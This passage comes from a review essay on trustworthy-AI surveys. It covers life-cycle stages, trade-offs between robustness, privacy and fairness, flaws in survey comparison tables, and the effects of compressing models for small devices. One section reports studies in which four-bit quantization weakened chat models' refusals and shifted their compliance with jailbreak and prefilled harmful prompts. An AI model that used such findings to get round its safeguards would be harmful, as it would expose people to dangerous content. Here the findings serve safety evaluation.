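| Testing | Testing | Model verification | Development | Development | Testing, validation |
| Putting it into use | Inference | Model deployment | Deployment | Deployment | Deployment |
| Monitoring | (none) | Model deployment | Deployment | Deployment | Monitoring |
| Retirement | (none) | (none) | (none) | (none) | (none) |

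Li and colleagues' fifth stage, management, has no row because it applies throughout the life cycle.

Toreini and colleagues call their sequence a chain of trust because each stage depends on earlier ones. They divide the chain into data-centric stages, up to feature engineering, and model-centric stages, from training to inference, when the model is used to make predictions or decisions. They acknowledge that training, testing and use overlap when a model keeps learning from new data.

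The same words also mean different things in different surveys. For Li and colleagues, "development" consists mainly of testing, while for Kowald and colleagues it includes building, documenting and evaluating the model. Kuehnert and colleagues distinguish testing, which checks that the software works properly with various inputs, from validation, which checks whether qualities such as accuracy and fairness are good enough for release. A model that never crashes and always returns an answer could pass testing but fail validation.

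Kuehnert and colleagues also distinguish the stage a tool addresses from the stage at which people use it. A model card, a short document about a model's properties and limits, is useful to people after release, but they assign it to statistical modelling because it describes choices made at that stage. Two surveys could therefore put the same tool in different stages without disagreeing about what it does.

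### What a late start leaves out

The life cycles in Toreini et al., Ashmore et al. and Li et al. all begin with data, after somebody has decided that an AI system is the right solution and what it should predict. Kuehnert et al. treat these decisions as two separate stages. In the value-proposition stage, an organisation investigates the problem and asks whether adding AI would be a net benefit over the status quo. In problem formulation, it translates its needs into technical choices.

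Suppose a clinic's nurses refer 150 of every 1,000 patients to a dermatologist and catch 18 of the 20 dangerous skin lesions (the figures are invented). A new model catches 19 but refers 300 patients. If the dermatologist can see only 200 in time, the other 100 have to wait, and some of them may have cancer. The clinic could be worse off with the model, even though the model finds more dangerous lesions. A team that starts with data would probably measure how many dangerous lesions the model catches, but might never compare its 300 referrals with the nurses' 150.

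Problem formulation can go wrong even when using AI is worthwhile. A hospital that wants to find its sickest patients may train a model to predict patients' costs, because it has good cost records. The model could predict costs very accurately and still miss people who are ill but have had little treatment. Cleaner data wouldn't help, because the hospital chose the wrong thing to predict.

Where a life cycle starts can also affect which faults people notice. *Trustworthy, responsible, ethical AI in manufacturing and supply chains* describes a system that monitors factory workers' body movements to check that they follow the correct steps. The training data came only from men, so the system often flags women's correct work as wrong. The paper discusses this under data collection and classifies the risk as biased training data. Recording women as well might fix the bias, but the factory would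 still have to decide whether to monitor its workers' bodies at all. The paper mentions questionable surveillance of workers in its introduction, but its life cycle has no stage for dealing with it.

The surveys that start late include some material on the earlier decisions. Liu and colleagues make decision-makers, one of their five roles, responsible for deciding whether to build a system, and say they should know its benefits and risks. Li and colleagues cover algorithmic impact assessment, which evaluates a developer's claims and looks for negative effects, but they put it under auditing in the management stage. A team could use it before collecting any data, but a reader going through the stages in order would find it near the end.

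All five life-cycle models omit retirement, which the OECD made a separate phase in 2024. If the clinic stops using the skin-lesion model, it may want to delete the photographs to protect its patients' privacy, but a patient whom the model wrongly reassured may need them to make a complaint. Wu and colleagues' definition of data governance applies until someone destroys or archives the data, but they don't have a stage for retirement either.

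### Conflicts between requirements

Requirements can support each other. Liu and colleagues report that models trained to resist attacks tend to produce clearer maps of which parts of an image mattered, and that training a model for better explanations can make it more robust. But they also describe several conflicts between requirements, as do Li and colleagues.

#### Robustness and accuracy

Tsipras and colleagues, whom Li and colleagues cite, use a simple mathematical model to explain why adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. Here is a version of the model with invented numbers.

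Suppose each image shows a cat (y = 1) or a dog (y = −1). One strong feature, such as the shape of the ears, equals y in 90% of images and −y in the rest. There are also 100 weak features, such as details of the fur. Each has a mean of 0.3y and a standard deviation of 1, independently of the others, so a model that used only one of them would be right about 62% of the time. The average of all 100 has the same mean but a standard deviation of only 1/√100 = 0.1. Its mean is therefore three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, and a model that uses this average is right 99.9% of the time.

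An attacker who changes every feature by up to 0.6 can move the mean of the weak features from 0.3y to −0.3y, which reduces the model's accuracy to 0.1%. The strong feature only shrinks from 1 to 0.4, so its sign stays the same. A model that uses only the strong feature is right 90% of the time with or without the attack. Adversarial training pushes a model towards such features, and the model loses almost 10 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary images because the weak features contained real information.

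Mądry and colleagues measured a loss of this kind on CIFAR-10 in 2017. Their ordinary network classified 95.2% of unaltered images correctly but only 3.5% under attack. With adversarial training, the figures were 87.3% and 45.8%. The conflict was milder but still present in Bunzel's 2026 comparison, where the most robust model had a loss of 5.9 points. The two studies used different attacks and models, so their results are only roughly comparable.

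These figures allow a simple calculation. Let *q* be the share of images that someone attacks, *l* the accuracy that a robust model loses on ordinary images and *g* the accuracy that it gains on attacked ones. The robust model makes fewer errors overall if:

*q* × *g* > (1 − *q*) × *l*, or equivalently *q* > *l* / (*l* + *g*)

For the 2017 networks, *l* is 7.9 points and *g* is 42.3, so the robust network was better if attackers altered more than about 16% of the images. For 2026, suppose the ordinary model gets every attacked image wrong, while the robust model gets 75.28% right, as in Bunzel's comparison. The threshold is then 5.9 / (5.9 + 75.28), or about 7%.

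Nobody would expect attackers to alter anywhere near 7% of the images in an app that sorts holiday photographs, so the ordinary model is better there. At a border gate with face recognition, letting in an impostor may do 100 times as much harm as an ordinary error. With the same accuracy figures, the robust model would be better there once attackers altered about one image in 1,300. The share of altered images also depends on which model is used, because attackers are more likely to try a method that works.

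#### Robustness and privacy

Liu and colleagues describe a finding by Song and colleagues that adversarial training can make membership inference easier. Robust models typically overfit, or adapt too closely to their training examples, and treat those examples differently from new ones.

Suppose a robust model's answer stays the same under small changes for 90 of 100 training photographs but only 50 of 100 others (invented figures). An attacker guesses that a photograph was in the training set if the answer stays the same and that it wasn't if the answer changes. These guesses are right for 90 training photographs and 50 others, or 70% of the 200. If an ordinary model's answer stays the same for 20 of the training photographs and 10 of the others, the same method is right for 20 training photographs and 90 others, or 55%, only slightly better than chance.

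Li and colleagues seem to contradict this explanation when they write that adversarial robustness reduces overfitting, though elsewhere they cite research with results in both directions. The two surveys may be describing different things. A model that is robust on new images as well as old ones would give this attacker little useful information, but adversarial training often fails to produce such a model. Li and colleagues also mention that differential privacy can make models more robust. The conflict may therefore be between particular methods more than between robustness and privacy in general.

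#### Fairness, privacy and accuracy

Liu and colleagues cite a proof by Cummings and colleagues that differential privacy and exact equal opportunity are incompatible in classification. Liu and colleagues call it "unlikely" that a model can have both, which is weaker than the result. The idea is roughly as follows, for the strict form of differential privacy in which δ = 0:

1. If a private algorithm can produce a certain classifier from one dataset, it must also be able to produce it after somebody changes a single record.
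2. If the algorithm produces only classifiers that are exactly fair on their data, that classifier must be exactly fair on the changed dataset too.
3. By changing one record after another, one can reach any dataset of the same size, so the classifier must be exactly fair on all of them.
4. Only a classifier that gives every applicant the same chance can do this, and such a classifier is useless to a bank.

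The conflict is much less serious if the bank accepts a small difference between groups. Cummings and colleagues also showed that a classifier can satisfy both differential privacy and approximate fairness.

Fairness can also conflict with robustness. Liu and colleagues report that adversarial training can create large differences in accuracy and robustness between groups, even when the training data contain equal numbers of examples from each. The groups in the work they cite are categories of images, such as cats and ships, so that work doesn't directly show that people would be treated unequally.

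Li and colleagues warn that efforts to make a system fair may reduce its accuracy for some groups. In an extreme case, the second bank in the earlier example could equalise its approval rates most easily by rejecting good applicants in group A at random.

Even definitions of fairness conflict. Besides demographic parity and equalised odds, Li and colleagues describe sufficiency, which requires that people who receive the same decision have the same chance of the outcome in every group. In the example where equalised odds held exactly, the bank approved 60 people in group A, of whom 48 would repay, and 45 in group B, of whom 24 would repay. An approved applicant therefore has an 80% chance of repaying in group A and a 53% chance in group B, so sufficiency fails.

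#### Explanation and privacy

Showing the most similar cases from the training data is a clear way to explain a diagnosis, but it may expose photographs of real patients. Li and colleagues warn that too much openness can also reveal trade secrets or help attackers. Toreini and colleagues expect auditability to reduce privacy somewhat, because auditors need access to information about the system.

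Li and colleagues sensibly suggest giving the public, operators and auditors different amounts of information, which could remove much of the conflict. An auditor under a duty of confidentiality could inspect the photographs, while a patient could receive an explanation that doesn't show anyone else's skin. This approach helps less when the patient wants to check the auditor's conclusion.

### Who decides, and how?

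The surveys give little guidance on resolving conflicts between requirements. Liu and colleagues advise a trade-off "according to our needs" but don't say whose needs count. In the loan example, the bank, the applicants it approves and those it wrongly rejects have different needs. Li and colleagues recommend careful attention to whether requirements are compatible and cite two studies as a starting point. Apart from their suggestion about different audiences, they don't explain how to choose between incompatible requirements.

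Wu and colleagues select dimensions according to the objective of a particular application. For a public transport project, they name fairness, accountability and sustainability. They also examine methods through ethical theories based on utility, duty and natural law. This helps explain why reasonable people disagree about these trade-offs, though a team would still have to choose between the theories. Someone who judges by utility may be satisfied with the calculation of *q* above, while someone who judges by duty may object that a bank owes every applicant equal treatment, regardless of the effect on total errors.

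A practical approach would be to set minimum standards and choose the best overall option that meets them. The clinic might require at least 85% accuracy for every skin tone, then choose the most robust model that qualifies. To check this, it would have to collect data on skin tone, which would slightly reduce privacy. Toreini and colleagues cite a review by Whittlestone and colleagues, who found that policy frameworks often omit such connections, for example that work against discrimination may lead to leaks of private data.

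The value-proposition and problem-formulation stages seem the best time to set these standards, because a team that has already chosen a training method may have settled the conflict without noticing. Lu and colleagues distinguish the users of a system, such as loan officers, from the people its decisions affect, such as loan applicants. Applicants are seldom present when a developer picks a method, so the team should at least write down which requirement it sacrificed, by how much, and what estimate of the risks it relied on. Auditors and applicants could then check or challenge that estimate.

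## Are the gaps that surveys report in one another real?

A new survey usually includes a table comparing it with earlier ones. Most claims about what Kaur, Liu, Li and their colleagues leave out come from such tables. The people who make these tables also have to explain why the field needs another survey, which gives them a reason to find gaps. The earlier surveys' own texts show that several of the reported gaps are real but narrower than the tables suggest.

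### Do the surveys assume central computers?

*A Survey on Trustworthy Edge Intelligence* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reviews AI that runs on or near the device that collects the data, such as a phone, sensor or car, instead of in a data centre. Wang, Wang and colleagues compare it with nine earlier surveys, three on trustworthy AI and six on edge intelligence, and list it as the only survey in a third category, trustworthy edge intelligence.

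They describe the first three surveys as human-centred, computational and life-cycle reviews, and their reference list confirms that these are the surveys by Kaur, Liu and Li. They write that all three concentrate primarily on "scenarios where computational resources are centralized". They make a weaker claim in their table, where the column for network scenarios has "Not specific" for each of the three.

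Assuming that a system runs in a data centre is a different fault from not specifying where it runs. If a survey assumes a data centre, its methods may not work on a phone. If it doesn't specify a location, they may work, but the reader has to find out. For a developer of small devices, it matters more whether the survey explains how too little memory, energy or time can make a system less trustworthy.

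Liu and colleagues don't assume central computers throughout. They name phones and sensors as examples of participants in federated learning, and list its efficiency across large and varied collections of devices as an unsolved problem.

The energy-saving methods in their chapter on environmental well-being would also help with small devices. One tool they describe, NeuralPower, estimates before deployment how much power and time each layer of an image model will need. Its developers also propose an "energy-precision ratio" for weighing energy use against accuracy.

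But Liu and colleagues include these methods because energy use harms the environment. A hearing aid uses too little energy to do much environmental harm, but if its battery is empty by noon, its owner may not hear a car coming. When they discuss unequal access to computing power, they mean researchers who cannot afford the machines for large models. Their future directions include human agency, the credibility of AI content and the interactions between requirements, but not limited hardware.

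Li and colleagues say more about devices. They mention phones, robots, drones and cars, and include a paragraph on trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor that the normal operating system cannot interfere with, such as ARM's TrustZone and Intel's SGX. They write that AI runs on everything from servers to phones and embedded systems (computers built into other products), and that attacks on this hardware threaten robustness, security and privacy. Their focus here is on attackers, and they don't discuss whether a small device has enough memory and processing time for such protection.

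Li and colleagues come closer to the limits themselves in two remarks. Under robustness, they warn that a very high-resolution image might make a poorly built recognition system hang. Under transparency, they want developers to disclose a system's hardware requirements. Their most relevant passage is about testing.

### Hardware-in-the-loop simulation

In an ordinary software simulation, the developer's computer runs both the driving software and an artificial world of roads and cars. Hardware-in-the-loop simulation keeps the artificial world but runs the driving software on the chip that will go into the real car. One cycle looks roughly like this:

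1. The simulator works out what the car's camera would see and sends the picture to the chip.
2. The chip runs the model and returns a command, such as "brake".
3. The simulator moves the car accordingly, while the rest of the traffic keeps moving in real time.
4. The developers record how long the chip took, how much power it used and whether the car stayed safe.

Developers can also connect real sensors and actuators, the parts that carry out commands, such as a brake motor.

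Suppose the camera takes 30 pictures a second, and the model needs 20 milliseconds to process each one on the developer's computer but 90 on the car's chip (the figures are invented). The chip can process only about 11 pictures a second, so if it works through them in order, it falls further and further behind. After ten seconds, it is reacting to a picture more than six seconds old, and at 50 km/h the car has travelled almost 90 metres since the camera took it. A software simulation that waits for each answer before moving the traffic would not reveal this fault. An accuracy test would also miss it, because the model gives the same answers on both machines.

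Li and colleagues call the technique particularly helpful for systems in which delay and power use are critical, such as self-driving cars. Their look-up table lists it under both robustness and generalisation, so they connect the limits of hardware with trustworthiness. But the passage is only two sentences long, and they don't explain what a team should do if the chip is too slow. The team could buy a better chip, or it could use a smaller model or process fewer pictures, either of which might make the car miss more pedestrians.

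So Wang and colleagues are wrong if they mean that Liu and Li consider only data centres, though the word "primarily" allows for exceptions. They are right that neither survey has much on how scarce memory, energy or computing time affects the other requirements, which is the main subject of Wang and colleagues' survey.

The evidence on Kaur and colleagues is indirect. Kinney and colleagues cite the 2022 survey, together with another work, for federated learning, and the shorter review by Kaur and colleagues discusses a vehicle whose sensor fails. Both examples involve computing outside a data centre, so the literal version of the claim is doubtful here too. Neither example settles the part of the claim about whether Kaur and colleagues discuss limited memory or energy.

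Wang and colleagues also believe that they are the first to summarise trustworthy edge intelligence comprehensively. Li and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Kumar and colleagues on trustworthy AI in pervasive computing (computing spread across everyday devices). That paper isn't among the nine surveys in the comparison table, so readers won't learn of it there, though at six pages it may well not count as comprehensive.

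### Conflicting labels for Kaur and colleagues

Wang and colleagues call Kaur and colleagues' survey human-centred, but Kowald and colleagues group it with Li and colleagues' survey as a technical account that focuses on requirements such as transparency, privacy and robustness. Kowald and colleagues say their own review adds to such work by also covering human-centred and legal requirements, such as fairness, accountability and human agency.

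Two of these three examples are inaccurate. Kaur and colleagues list fairness and accountability among their five requirements, and Li and colleagues list both among their eight. Li and colleagues also class fairness, accountability and privacy as ethical rather than technical requirements. Two pages after the comparison, Kowald and colleagues themselves cite both reviews by Kaur's group for four principles that include fairness and respect for human autonomy.

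The third example is sound because neither the 2022 survey by Kaur and colleagues nor the one by Li and colleagues makes human agency a requirement.

The two labels are based on different criteria. Wang and colleagues, who describe their survey as written "from the perspective of human involvement", look at who does the work, while Kowald and colleagues look at what the work is meant to achieve. Suppose a loan officer checks a sample of a model's decisions to find out how often it is wrong. This method is human-centred by the first criterion because it depends on a person, and technical by the second because it aims to make the model more reliable.

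How a survey is described also depends on what it is compared with. Wang and colleagues compare the survey with those by Liu and Li, which focus more on algorithms and engineering. Kowald and colleagues compare it with their own review, which has a whole section on human agency. Both descriptions are defensible, but a reader couldn't learn from either whether the survey covers, say, an applicant's right to contest a decision.

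Kowald and colleagues also say that, to the best of their knowledge, they are the first to discuss how to establish and evaluate all six of their requirements across the life cycle. Li and colleagues had already done much of this. They discuss how to evaluate each of their own requirements, with suggestions such as attack tests for robustness, checklists for reproducibility and impact assessments for privacy. The claim to be first therefore depends mostly on human agency, the only one of the six that Li and colleagues don't treat as a requirement.

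Li and colleagues are not always fair to their predecessors either. In their appendix, they cite the survey by Liu and colleagues as an example of literature that "briefly surveys" the technology, although the survey's journal version has 59 pages. In one passage they credit the paper by Kumar and colleagues with a comprehensive breakdown of requirements, and in another they call it a brief review.

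Li and colleagues conclude that no existing framework covers research, engineering and management together. This seems true of Liu and colleagues' survey, because it is organised by requirement. But Li and colleagues also judge a set of Google tools, Responsible AI with TensorFlow, to be insufficient, although they say it has libraries for every step from defining the problem to deployment. They cite their case studies as the reason but don't name anything the tools fail to do, so readers can't check whether this gap is real.

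### Ratings in two surveys from 2026

Two recent surveys use grades instead of descriptions. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews AI that acts in or reasons about the physical world, such as robots and self-driving cars. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews language models that plan and carry out tasks with tools.

| | Yang and colleagues | Syed and colleagues |
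|---|---|---|
| Columns | Physical systems; end-to-end life cycle; governance; putting governance into practice | Architecture; safety and security; alignment and oversight; transparency; privacy; governance; life cycle; evaluation of agents |
| Grades | Comprehensive, partial, not covered | Substantial, partial, limited, not a primary focus |
| Earlier surveys rated | 21 | 4 |
| Top grades for their own survey | 4 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
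| Most top grades for any earlier survey | 3 of 4 | 2 of 8 |

Yang and colleagues grade physical systems as "not covered" in a survey by Li and colleagues that appears from its description to be the life-cycle survey. Yet Li and colleagues discuss simulators for robots, emergency landings for drones, test tracks, and laser sensors that pick up beams from other vehicles, and they include a case study on self-driving cars. "Partial" would be the obvious grade, and Yang and colleagues give it to a work that they describe as being about the ethics of creative and generative AI.

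They probably knew the life-cycle survey well, since their corresponding author, Peng Qi, has the same name as its second author. The table's design is a likelier cause than unfamiliarity. The column is defined as a focus on physical systems, but the grades measure coverage. Li and colleagues cover physical systems without focusing on them, so raters will reach different results depending on whether they follow the column's definition or the grades.

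Yang and colleagues go further in their text than in their table, listing functional safety certification among the requirements that frameworks for digital AI lack "entirely". But Li and colleagues name ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, as guidance for self-driving cars. They give it only a few words, so Yang and colleagues could fairly have called the treatment thin.

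In another column, the grade seems too generous. Yang and colleagues define an end-to-end life cycle as one that starts with research and design, but they give Li and colleagues the top grade for it even though the first of Li and colleagues' five stages is data preparation. The errors therefore don't all favour the newer survey, and vague criteria may explain them better than bias does.

Syed and colleagues are more open about the limits of their table. They state in the caption that all the grades, including those for their own survey, are "author assessments" of how deeply a survey treats a topic and not independent judgements of quality. They give themselves only "partial" for architecture and for the evaluation of agents. They also admit in the text that a survey by Yu and colleagues classifies attacks in more detail than theirs. The table doesn't show this, because both surveys get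 the top grade for safety and security.

Syed and colleagues admit that their grades are subjective, but that doesn't make the grades accurate. They define "substantial" as a primary focus with analysis and mitigations, yet claim six primary focuses for one paper. They also give the top grade for life cycle to a framework that they say nobody has yet tested.

The comparison also depends on which surveys are in the table. Syed and colleagues compare their work only with surveys of agents, and rate none of them above "partial" for life cycle. That column would look different if the table included Li and colleagues. Syed and colleagues do say elsewhere that the life-cycle idea isn't new.

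A comparison table can mislead even when its grades are accurate, if the people who choose its columns are also being compared. Suppose ten surveys each cover six of ten equally important topics, chosen at random. If one team makes a table with its own six topics as the columns, its survey gets six ticks and the others get an average of 3.6. There are 210 ways to choose six topics from ten, so each of the other nine surveys has a 1 in 210 chance of matching all six, and the chance that none does is (209/210)⁹, or about 96%. Any of the ten teams could therefore almost certainly publish an accurate table in which only its own survey has every tick, although all ten cover the same number of topics.

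### What a fair comparison would need

Checking the texts confirms three of the reported gaps. Liu and Li say little about how scarce memory, energy and computing time affect trustworthiness. Kaur and Li don't make human agency a requirement, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in their own survey. Li and colleagues discuss physical systems only in places. All three gaps are differences of degree or classification, which a tick or a cross can't show.

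Clear criteria would help most. For limited hardware, a rater could ask four separate questions:

1. Does the survey mention devices with little memory, energy or computing power?
2. Does it explain how these limits can undermine a requirement such as robustness or fairness?
3. Does it give a method for dealing with the problem?
4. Does it report evidence that the method works?

Liu and colleagues pass the first test. They also describe methods for saving energy, but for a different purpose. Li and colleagues pass the first and arguably the second, since they list hardware-in-the-loop simulation under robustness. It is debatable whether the simulation also counts as a method for dealing with the problem, because it detects a slow chip without making it faster. Readers could settle such cases themselves if each answer came with the passage it relies on.

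At least two people who wrote none of the surveys should do the rating separately and report how often they agreed. The raw percentage isn't enough. Suppose two raters judge 40 cells, each marks 28 of them as covered, and they agree on 32, or 80%. If both had handed out their marks at random, they would still have agreed on about 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

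κ = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

With 0.52 out of a possible 1, these raters agree only moderately. They should probably clarify their criteria before anyone relies on the table.

The rows should come from a stated search, so that readers can notice if a relevant paper, like the one by Kumar and colleagues, is missing. The columns should come from outside sources, such as the seven European requirements and the OECD's seven phases, rather than from the new survey's table of contents. The teams whose work is rated should also have a chance to object. This is easiest when a survey appears in successive versions, like the one by Yang and colleagues, who announced an update for 1 December 2026.

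Few comparison tables meet these standards, but readers can easily check a reported gap by searching the survey for the relevant term. A search for "hardware" in the survey by Li and colleagues, for example, finds its passages on simulation and on protected processors.

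## What happens to trustworthiness on constrained hardware?

A model that runs well in a data centre is usually too large for a sensor, a hearing aid or a phone. Developers therefore shrink it, so the model people use is not exactly the one the team tested. The device may also be too slow for some methods the surveys recommend. And once the device is in someone's home or on a factory wall, the developer can't easily inspect or repair it.

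### The extra stage before deployment

The most tightly limited devices are microcontrollers, single-chip computers that often run for months on a battery. One popular board, the Arduino Nano 33 BLE Sense, has 1 MB of storage, 256 KB of working memory and a 64 MHz processor. Wu, Tarkoma and Morabito (2025), in *Consolidating TinyML Lifecycle with Large Language Models*, compare the life cycle of models for such boards with the ordinary one. After training, the developer has to:

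1. compress the model, usually by quantization or pruning
2. convert it into a format that the device's machine-learning library can read
3. compile it into code for the particular chip
4. load it onto the device.

Many microcontrollers can only calculate with whole numbers, so quantization is often unavoidable. The developer chooses a step size S and stores each weight r as the whole number nearest to r/S. If S is 0.1, the device stores 0.34 as 3 and reads it back as 0.3. With four bits, each weight can take only sixteen values.

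Suppose a wristband detects falls from two sensor readings, a and b, and raises an alarm if 0.34a + 0.26b is more than 0.5. Quantization rounds both weights to 0.3. For a = 1 and b = 0.65, the total drops from 0.509 to 0.495, so the alarm no longer goes off. For a = 0.6 and b = 1.1, it rises from 0.490 to 0.510, so the alarm now goes off. Over a large test set, such changes can cancel out, so the overall accuracy may stay the same even though different people get a wrong result.

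In *No Trust without regulation!* (2023), Terrier, of the French institute CEA List, asks how engineers can check that the optimised code still passes the earlier tests. The chip's calculation libraries, other programs on the same processor, and memory faults can also affect the result. If a fault flips the top bit of an eight-bit 3, the device reads −125, which changes the wristband's model weight from 0.3 to −12.5.

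The record of where the data came from remains true after a model is compressed. A differential-privacy guarantee also holds, as long as nobody uses the private data again to guide the compression. But accuracy, fairness and robustness depend on what the model outputs, so the team has to measure them again on the final version.

### Pruning and bias

Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*, pruned three language models and tested whether they relied more on stereotypes afterwards. They used 12,148 questions that don't contain enough information for an answer. A question might mention an old man and a young man and ask which of them struggles with his phone. The model can choose either man or say that it can't tell, which is the correct answer. The bias score is the share of answers that follow the stereotype, so a model that always answers correctly scores 0 and one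 that guesses at random scores about 0.333.

The researchers removed 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the weights and ran every question five times. One of their three pruning methods, Wanda, multiplies the size of each weight by the typical size of its input and removes the weights with the lowest products. For example, it would keep a weight of 0.2 with inputs around 2 (a product of 0.4) and remove a weight of 0.5 with inputs around 0.1 (a product of 0.05). The table shows the results for Wanda. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a small rise means the model still writes well.

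| Model | Bias score before | At 50% pruning | At 70% pruning | Rise in perplexity at 50% | At 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (9 billion weights) | 0.065 | 0.065 | 0.332 | 46.5% | 657% |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 0.282 | 0.519 | 0.405 | 3.5% | 62.8% |
| Phi-3.5 mini (3.8 billion) | 0.149 | 0.144 | 0.381 | 27.6% | 337% |

Mistral at 50% is worrying because it chose the stereotype more than half the time, yet its perplexity hardly changed. A developer who checked only perplexity would have released the model. Gemma and Phi became no more biased overall at 50%.

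Rath and Maliakkal conclude that "smarter" pruning is more dangerous because it preserves fluency and amplifies bias most. At 50% pruning, this is true only of Mistral. Phi had a much higher bias score, about a third in every category, when the researchers simply removed its smallest weights.

They also stress that at 70%, 47% to 59% of the questions on which a model had never chosen the stereotype became biased. But they count a question as biased after a single stereotyped answer in five runs. If a model guessed independently each time, about 87% of questions would count as biased (1 − (2/3)⁵). Gemma's answers at 70% divide almost equally among the three options, so it seems to have started guessing rather than become prejudiced. At that level it is still useless for these questions, but the developer would have seen the problem in the perplexity figure.

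The pruned models also took up exactly as much storage as before and ran no faster, because standard formats store a removed weight as a zero and the chip still multiplies by it. Removing whole units or layers saves space, but Rath and Maliakkal didn't test how this affects bias.

Research on which cases pruning harms began with image models. According to Rath and Maliakkal, Hooker and colleagues found in 2019 that pruning systematically affects some examples more than others, and in 2020 that compression amplifies unequal treatment of under-represented groups. These effects are easy to miss in overall accuracy. In the skin-lesion example, only 5% of the test images showed dark skin, so if compression reduced accuracy on those images from 60% to 44% and changed nothing else, overall accuracy would fall only from 90.4% to 89.6%.

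Other decisions besides pruning matter too. *Tiny, always-on and fragile* (2022) reports experiments in which choices made during both training and compression widened performance differences between groups of users. A team that checks fairness only once, before making these choices, may therefore miss the cause of those differences.

### Quantization and refusals

Chat models on phones and laptops are usually compressed copies that store each weight in four bits. Someone other than the original developer often makes the copy, and people usually check only that it is still capable.

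*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) examined whether checking the quality of a model's replies is enough to show that it remains safe after its weights are rounded. The study measured reply quality and how often the model refused harmful requests across 51 combinations of six models and several number formats. In nine combinations, quality held steady or rose while the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. The worst case was a Llama model with about a billion weights, whose quality score rose by 8.5 points. Rounding the weights is unlikely to improve a model that much, so the rise may reflect how quality was scored rather than a real improvement.

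Seven of the nine cases came from two popular four-bit methods, AWQ and GPTQ, which Kadadekar tested in only eleven combinations. In the widely used GGUF format, eight-, six- and five-bit versions changed the refusal rate by less than three percentage points. AI models did the grading. The largest model tested had about seven billion weights, so the results may not hold for much larger ones.

If 4-bit quantization weakens a chat model's refusals, the cause might be the particular pattern of rounding errors, or any change of the same size to the weights might have the same effect. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) describes an experiment designed to distinguish these explanations, covering three chat models with three to four billion weights each.

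Two of the three models changed, one becoming more likely to comply with harmful requests and the other less likely. When Kaya gave a Qwen model a harmful request and wrote the first few words of a compliant reply for it, the original went on to produce harmful content 18.0% of the time and the four-bit copy 24.2%. A Llama model complied with 45.0% of 400 jailbreak prompts, which try to get a model to break its rules, and its four-bit copy complied with 34.8%. But the copy also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it hadn't become better at recognising harm. The third model showed no significant change.

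Kaya then replaced the real rounding error with random errors of the same size. These moved the rates by up to several points in either direction, but the average shift was close to zero. Reversing the sign of the real error reversed the shift, and with the reversed error at half size, Llama complied 5.8 points less often than the original. The effect therefore depends on the particular rounding pattern, and two copies with the same number of bits can behave differently. A four-bit GGUF version, for example, didn't shift either model's rate.

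The rates didn't measurably change in eight-bit copies, but the verdict on the reply changed for 3% to 10% of prompts. These changes make small tests unreliable. If 10% of verdicts change at random, a comparison on 100 prompts will typically be off by about three percentage points (√(0.1/100) ≈ 0.03), and one on 1,000 prompts by about one point.

Quantization can also change a model's biases while barely changing its overall bias score. Rath and Maliakkal cite a study of 50 quantized models by Hua and colleagues, in which up to 21% of responses changed between biased and unbiased. Overall bias scores moved by less than 2%, but differences between demographic groups were as large as 18.6%.

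### When compression does little harm

*Silent Alarm* (2026) cites work by Hong and colleagues in which compressing a model with moderate four-bit quantization sometimes preserved or even improved its trustworthiness.

*Large Models for Small Devices* (Das, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports several good results for accuracy. In one study it reviews, a small model for recognising leaf diseases on phones was right 97.46% of the time, compared with 99.15% for the four much larger models it had learned from. In the paper's own tests, a small language model with roughly five bits per weight still scored 93.85 out of 100 on a standard reading test, but pruning just 1% of the channels in some of its layers lowered its score by 16 points. Pruning reduced the size of models that label the parts of an image by almost 80% with hardly any loss, so a method's results on one task are a poor guide to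 its results on another.

Das and colleagues also ran compressed models on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer the size of a credit card. Pruning made some language models' files 21–49% larger, because the weights no longer fitted the blocks in which the file format stores them. The pruned models also wrote longer answers, and in the worst case the device took 3.4 times as long.

One pruned and retrained model answered 71% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, but it gave the same answer to 97% of them. If about 70% of the correct answers are "yes", always answering "yes" would score about as well. The model's balanced accuracy, which averages its accuracy on "yes" questions and "no" questions, was only 52.6%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

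### What a microcontroller has time for

Even a perfect copy of a model may run on a device that can't support the methods meant to make it trustworthy. As an illustration, take a microcontroller with 1 MB of storage and a 200 KB model that needs 20 milliseconds per run. Suppose the team wants three things:

- **An uncertainty estimate.** Five separately trained models answer, and disagreement between them is a warning. They take up 1,000 KB of the 1,024 KB available, which leaves 24 KB for all the other software.
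- **An explanation.** LIME, with 1,000 altered versions of the input, takes 20 seconds.
- **A robustness certificate.** Randomised smoothing, with 100,000 noisy copies of the input, takes 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes.

The storage is realistic, since it matches the Arduino board. Somvanshi, Islam and colleagues (2025), in *From Tiny Machine Learning to Tiny Deep Learning*, describe models of a few hundred kilobytes as common and report that some need less than 20 milliseconds per run. But the speed may be optimistic. Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues (2026), in *VECODI*, measured 1.16 seconds per run for a 76 KB image model on a microcontroller. At that speed, the waiting times are much longer:

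| Task | Runs | At 20 milliseconds per run | At 1.16 seconds per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prediction | 1 | 0.02 seconds | 1.16 seconds |
| Uncertainty estimate | 5 | 0.1 seconds | 5.8 seconds |
| Explanation | 1,000 | 20 seconds | 19 minutes |
| Certificate | 100,000 | 33 minutes | 32 hours |

The numbers of models and runs are assumptions, and a team could choose smaller ones. For the certificate, the benefit of more runs is easy to calculate. Suppose all *n* noisy copies get the same answer. One can then be 99.9% confident that the true share of copies with this answer is at least *p* = 0.001^(1/*n*). The certificate guarantees that no change to the input smaller than R will alter the majority answer, where:

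R = σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

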